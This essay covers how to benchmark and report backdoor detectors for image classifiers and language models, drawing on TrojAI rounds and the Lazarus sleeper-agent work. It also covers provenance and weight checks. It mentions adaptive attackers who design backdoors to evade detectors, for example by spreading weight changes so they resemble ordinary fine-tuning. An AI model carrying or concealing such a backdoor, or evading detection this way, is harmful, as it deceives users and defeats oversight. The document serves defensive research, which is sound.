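A benchmark needs clean models from many trainers to reveal false alarms on unusual but harmless models. Public repositories offer models from many trainers, but nobody can be certain that a stranger's model is clean. If 1% of the downloaded models labelled clean had backdoors, a perfect detector would seem to have a false positive rate of 1%. Organisers can avoid this by training unusual clean models themselves, but that costs more and produces less variety.

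Attackers who know the defence are harder to include. Developers could submit a finished detector, and a separate team could then study it and build backdoored models that evade it. A detector that works only because nobody has tried to beat it would then fail during testing instead of after deployment. But each detector would face different models, so the scores would not be strictly comparable, and an unskilled attacking team would make a poor detector look good. Giving every attacking team the same published limits on time and computing would help with both problems.

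A benchmark also needs to vary the training conditions, including ones that seem too minor to matter. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which testers trained linear probes to recognise when a language model's backdoor was active. When the attacker's reply always came immediately after the trigger in the backdoor's training text, the best probes had an average AUC of 0.998. When the reply came at a random point later in the text, the average fell to 0.865. The placement of the reply predicted the probes' success better than the attack success rate did. A benchmark that used only immediate replies would have suggested that the probes were almost perfect.

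There are quickly too many combinations to cover. Five attacks, four network designs, three poisoning rates, three learning rates and three lengths of training make 540 combinations, and training ten backdoored models for each would take 5,400 models. Organisers can instead draw settings at random from these ranges, which shows how a detector does on average. Even random sampling is difficult for language models. TrojAI's three rounds on large language models had 194 models in total, about 1% of all TrojAI models, but took up a quarter of its storage.

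### What to measure and report

Detecting a backdoor, recovering its trigger and repairing the model need separate scores, because success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Recovery is the hardest of the three to score when the trigger is an image. A 2024 competition used people as judges. Its organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier, kept four secret from the entrants, and asked 100 people to identify each recovered trigger from a list of eight options.

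One team of TrojAI testers entered a method that cleans up a recovered trigger with an image generator, which came second on average. Of the people who saw its results, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 85% recognised a fork. Only 5% recognised elephant skin, a trigger that changes the texture of the whole image, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Asking people to identify triggers is slower than calculating a similarity score, but it measures whether an investigator could use the result.

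For detection, a benchmark should report the false positive rate at a threshold the developers fixed before the test. The largest requirement is the thousands of clean models needed to show that false alarms are very rare.

Developers should also repeat their runs and report an interval, since a single lucky run could easily reverse a ranking, although this multiplies the computation required.

Finally, results should appear separately for each type of attack, because an average depends on how many models of each type the organisers happened to include. This takes more models than one might expect. To estimate a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence and in the least favourable case, the number needed is

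n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

With ten types of attack, that comes to 960 backdoored models. Building that many is feasible for small image classifiers but not yet for large language models, where a benchmark will have to report wide intervals and leave many questions open.

### What researchers can do now, and at what price

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations that they say have known solutions, and list nine challenges that need more research. Most of the recommendations concern testing. Researchers should publish their code, as about 80% of the surveyed papers already do, and report running time, which only about 5% do. They should choose varied datasets, networks and attacks instead of just adding more. The attacks should hide in different places and include both simple and adaptive ones. Researchers should also tune and check a defence on several datasets, measure its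 effect on clean models, repeat their runs, and agree on a standard procedure.

The challenges mostly concern the defences. Nobody yet has a defence that works across network designs, trigger types and poisoning rates without retuning, runs in a reasonable time, and needs neither extra models nor the original training data.

This division is useful, but some items seem misplaced. A standard procedure counts as ready, although researchers have yet to agree on one and somebody would have to maintain it. The inconsistent naming of measures counts as an open challenge, although researchers would only need to agree on the names. Adaptive testing is only half ready, because researchers can try to evade a defence but don't know when they have tried hard enough. The recommendations also omit two requirements that have no ready solution, attack types unknown to developers and clean models from strangers.

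A benchmark would need a lot of computing. Abad and colleagues used 170 days of it for 2,798 completed runs, at about an hour and a half each. With preparation and failed attempts, the study used a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some runs on ImageNet-1K hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Repeating every run ten times, as the researchers did for one configuration, would take more than 1,700 days.

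One proposal is a public list of baseline results, so that new papers can compare their results with those of earlier defences without rerunning them all. This would save a great deal of computing if new papers used exactly the same set-up. But errors in the list would do more harm, because fewer people would have reason to repeat the original experiments.

### Public tests and secret ones

If a benchmark's test models and answers are public, developers can examine every failure and fix it. This helps research, but developers also learn to fit the benchmark, which makes its scores less reliable. If the models and answers are secret, outsiders can't check whether the labels are right, whether the planted triggers work, or whether an accident like the "mercury" phrase gives the answer away.

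Scores also gradually reveal information about a secret test set. A team that submits every 12 hours gets about 60 attempts a month. If its detectors only guess on a test of 100 models, its best attempt would still be expected to get about 62 right. On a holdout set of the same size, the same detector would be expected to get about 50 right. TrojAI's testers found no sign of this in the three image rounds they checked, but the rounds on large language models had no holdout set.

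One compromise is to keep a test set secret while it is in use, then publish the models, triggers and verdicts and start again with a new set. At the start, the organisers could publish a cryptographic hash of the answers, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed them later. If the organisers kept the old detectors' containers, they could also run those detectors on each new set to see whether scores rose because detectors improved or because the test got easier. But they would have to build a new test set every time, and a secret server may put people off. Reese and colleagues say they had hoped to involve more outside researchers than they did.

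### How to word a result

A careful test can still end in a careless claim. In TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, four teams had a scanner with a perfect AUC. Somebody could easily summarise this as:

> Four scanners detect backdoors in large language models with perfect accuracy.

A version that the evidence supports is longer:

On a test of 12 language models, the best entries from four teams ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. One organisation made all the models by fine-tuning, and each planted trigger was a word or phrase that worked more than 95% of the time. The same entries did worse when the triggers were weaker, and in the worst case did little better than chance.

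Readers can use the longer version to judge when the result should hold. The number of models matters because, if six of the 12 had backdoors, catching all six would be compatible with a true detection rate of 54%. The words "best entries" matter because the testers picked those entries by their scores. A cautious writer would add that "mercury laboratory thermometer" came from this period of the programme, so some of the backdoors may have been unusually easy to find. The claim gives no false positive rate because AUC doesn't provide one.

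### Choosing a model without a validated detector

People who must choose a model before a better benchmark exists can check whether anyone has changed the model since its developer released it. This is often easier than determining whether it contains a backdoor.

If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, the user can compare the file's hash with the one the developer published. Any change to the file gives a different hash. This works against an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name, which is one of the threats TrojAI considered. It also helps if somebody breaks into the repository. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, the largest such site.

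A fine-tuned model won't match its original, so the user has to compare the weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes work called Lazarus, in which Microsoft researchers showed that backdoors could be added to AI agents. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its stated original, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout the weights, so large changes in a few places are a reason to investigate.

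Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, says that AI agents can spot such changes if somebody asks them to look, but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He thinks reliable detection requires the unmodified weights, so users need to know where a model came from and that nobody altered it on the way. Microsoft had not seen criminals use the technique.

The advice to use AI agents as auditors is good, but the method needs the same kind of evidence as any other detector. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for the method. He adds that catching experimental changes doesn't show that it would catch an attacker who designs around it. Such an attacker might spread the changes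 more widely so that they look like ordinary fine-tuning.

Comparing a model with the official release also can't show whether the release itself has a backdoor. If a stranger poisoned the web pages that the developer trained on, or the developer is the attacker, the release already contains the backdoor and an exact copy passes every check. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on political subjects, for example, probably comes from the company's own training, so outsiders have no earlier trusted version to compare it with.

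Provenance records can cover part of this gap. A useful record lists the sources of the training data, who trained the model and with what code, and the hash of the weights after each stage. It can't prove that the data were harmless, but if someone later finds a poisoned source, the record shows which models it affected. These records are easy to keep during training but often impossible to reconstruct afterwards, so buyers who want them have to ask before training starts.

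Users can also limit what a backdoored model could do. Microsoft advises giving an AI agent only the permissions it needs, running the code it writes in an isolated environment, restricting its network access, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. These precautions work even if nobody has found a trigger, but they help more with an agent that runs commands than with a classifier whose wrong answer is itself the harm.
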